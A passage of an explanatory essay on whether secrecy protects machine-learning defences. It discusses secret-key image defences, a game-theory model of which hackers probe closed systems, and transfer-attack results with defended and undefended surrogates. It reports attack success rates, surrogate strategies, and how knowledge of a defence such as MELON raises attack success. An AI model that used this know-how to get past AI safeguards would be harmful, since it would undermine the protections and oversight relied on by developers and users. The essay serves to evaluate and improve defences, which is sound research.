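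In an earlier paper, *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, MaungMaung and Kiya (2020) say that their key meets both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions, since the owner can replace it by retraining and an attacker can't extract it from the model or the training data. But they also explicitly assume that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key. That assumption gives the attacker less access than Athalye and colleagues' minimum, and it rules out the queries that the second condition is about.

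Two months before the LoRA tests, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, acknowledged that well-designed adaptive attacks could get past the earlier key-based defence. They tried a classifier with five keys, picking one at random for each picture. Attackers who prepared surrogates with guessed keys and averaged over them succeeded 8.46% of the time with one key, 10.93% with three and 14.77% with five. The tests stopped at five, while the rate was still rising, whereas the attack on Gmail's scrambled model used 512 surrogates.

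Replacing a key also takes a lot of computation. Full training took about 900 minutes on four A100 processors, or 60 processor-hours. MaungMaung and colleagues want to give each device its own key, so that breaking into one self-driving car's classifier wouldn't help against the next. For 100,000 cars, that would take six million processor-hours. Training with LoRA takes only about 20 processor-hours per key, but the classifiers trained that way are the ones that failed.

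### Who finds the flaw first?

Security experts often say that openness helps defenders more than attackers, but they have mostly supported this with experience. Park and Park (2026) give a mathematical argument in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. In their simplest model, a friendly hacker who reports flaws and a malicious one who exploits them each choose between an open system, which costs nothing to examine, and a closed one, which costs $k$. Either hacker gains by finding a flaw first, but the malicious one gains more, because criminals can earn far more from a flaw than its owner usually pays for a report.

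If several hackers examine the same system, hacker $i$ finds the flaw first with probability

$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_j w(s_j)}$$

where $s_i$ is the hacker's skill and $w$ is a weight that rises with skill. A hacker who values success at $V$ chooses the closed system if

$$V\,(P_C - P_O) > k$$

where $P_C$ and $P_O$ are the hacker's chances of being first on the closed and open systems.

For example, suppose the closed system costs 2 to examine, but has less competition, which raises a hacker's chance of being first by 40 percentage points. If success is worth 10 to a malicious hacker, switching to the closed system gains them 4, which is more than the cost. If it is worth 3 to a friendly hacker of the same skill, switching gains only 1.2, so they stay with the open system. The cost keeps out more friendly hackers than malicious ones, so the people who examine the closed system are more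 likely to be malicious.

The exception to this selection effect is when examining the closed system costs more than half of what a flaw is worth to the malicious hacker. Both hackers may then choose the open system and leave the closed one alone. In the larger versions of the model, with many hackers, the open systems eventually become so crowded that some hackers choose closed ones instead. Park and Park prove that a malicious hacker is then more likely to be first on any closed system than on any open one. This result requires that there are enough hackers, that malicious hackers are more common among the most highly motivated, and that at least some friendly hackers can examine open systems at no cost.

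The number of hackers needed depends on the assumptions. Park and Park assumed that 20% of hackers are malicious and calculated cautious upper limits on the number needed for 54 combinations of other assumptions. Most were below 100. The highest was 4,303, for a case where closed systems are hard to examine, skill matters a lot, and malicious and non-malicious hackers have almost the same motivation. The theorem gives the direction of the difference but not its size, which could be small.

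The costs in the model include legal risk as well as technical work. Park and Park count a system as more open if its owner promises not to sue researchers who examine it in good faith. Hall and colleagues report that many prominent AI tools have terms of service that forbid or discourage research into the tools' weaknesses. Such terms probably deter well-meaning researchers more than criminals.

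### Can anyone fix an adversarial example?

In the model, a flaw is no longer a danger if a friendly hacker finds it first, because the owner can then fix it. In ordinary software, a code change can fix a flaw permanently. The owner of a classifier can retrain it on a reported adversarial example, but even full adversarial training leaves countless others. Hall and colleagues cite the AI researcher Sam Marks, who suggested that AI may have more in common with biosecurity than with computer security, because weaknesses are hard to fix in both AI and biosecurity.

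Park and Park's model leaves out what happens after someone discovers a flaw. They note that AI tools now find software bugs faster than people can fix them, so a backlog is growing. They think this could strengthen their result, because friendly hackers have less reason to look for flaws that nobody will fix. That makes malicious hackers even more likely to be the first to find flaws in closed systems. But the backlog also makes openness less useful, since a friendly discovery doesn't protect anyone if the flaw remains.

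Whether the theorem supports openness in machine learning therefore depends on the kind of flaw. Developers can fix some flaws. OpenAI and Google changed their services after researchers showed that token scores revealed part of a model, and Google replaced the public version of Magika in Gmail. Developers can also stop relying on a defence after someone shows that it doesn't work, even if nobody can repair it. These are good reasons to publish how a defence works. The case for publishing a classifier's weights is weaker, because outsiders would find adversarial examples that the owner can't remove.

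### What is it worth to know that a model has a defence?

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that secrecy can help the defender. They ran nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, 92 undefended and 89 defended. They chose transfer attacks because the attacker needs only one try, and a company can keep its weights secret and limit each customer's queries.

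The table shows the average error rates under attack:

| Images | Target | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 30.0% | 32.3% |

Attacks worked best when the surrogate and target were either both defended or both undefended, though the defences didn't need to be the same. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, attacks built on an undefended surrogate raised the error rate by 2.5 percentage points, while those built on a defended surrogate raised it by 8.1.

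Fenaux and colleagues then used game theory to calculate how much an attacker gains from knowing whether the target has a defence. They compared a game in which both sides choose in secret with one in which the attacker sees the defender's choice first. The average gain was 0.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the gain was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

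Both findings are correct because they measure different things. The factor of 3.2 compares a good choice of surrogate with a bad one, but an attacker can usually make the good choice without being told anything. In the CIFAR-10 rows of the table, a defended target has a lower error rate whichever surrogate the attacker uses. A sensible defender will therefore defend the model, and an attacker who realises this will use a defended surrogate.

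The choice is slightly less clear on ImageNet, where an undefended target would do a little better if the attacker always used a defended surrogate, with 31.3% errors instead of 32.3%. Given these average error rates, the defender should leave the model undefended about 8% of the time, so that the attacker can't be sure whether it is defended, and the attacker should use an undefended surrogate about 4% of the time. The expected error rate is then 32.2%, compared with 32.3% if the defender always defends the model and says so. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and only if some models really have no defence.

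Fenaux and colleagues conclude correctly that hiding whether a model is defended helps the defender, but the benefit is small. Their results are more useful for testing. Many earlier studies of transfer attacks used only undefended surrogates. With the best choice of attack, allowing defended surrogates as well made the attacks 3.73 times as damaging on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as damaging on ImageNet.

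They measured only how much it helps an attacker to know that a defence exists. Knowing how the defence works can help more. For example, full knowledge of MELON raised an attack's success rate from 76% to 95%.

### Testing with the secret and without it

Hall and colleagues accept that if a company has already built in the best protection it can, hiding the design may delay attackers, who must work out how the system operates before they can find a weakness. They don't ask companies to publish every detail, but they object to using secrecy as the main protection, because it gives the company false confidence and, in the long run, tends to make systems less robust.

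Hall and colleagues also say that openness itself may do harm when an AI system works towards a numerical target, as many do, because people who know the target can aim for it directly. For example, a spammer who knows exactly how a filter scores messages can write messages that score well. They know of no good parallel in computer security, where publishing a design doesn't normally make the system less useful. But they say that outsiders can't properly understand a system if its targets are secret.

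A developer can test a defence fairly without publishing its design. It can give its own testers the design and code, measure how well the defence holds up, and then keep whatever it likes secret at release. Any difficulty this secrecy adds for outsiders is extra protection beyond what the testers measured.

A developer whose defence depends on a secret key should test it both with the key secret and with the key known. Athalye and colleagues recommend that claims state the accuracy, the perturbation budget and the attacker's access, such as 90% accuracy for perturbations up to 0.031 against an attacker with full access. MaungMaung and colleagues report about 80% accuracy against an attacker without the key, but don't report the accuracy against one who has it. They acknowledge that it would be unfair to compare their result directly with adversarial training, which has no secret to protect.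 The public classifier they started from had 0% accuracy under attack, and the best adversarially trained model in their comparison had 59.56%.
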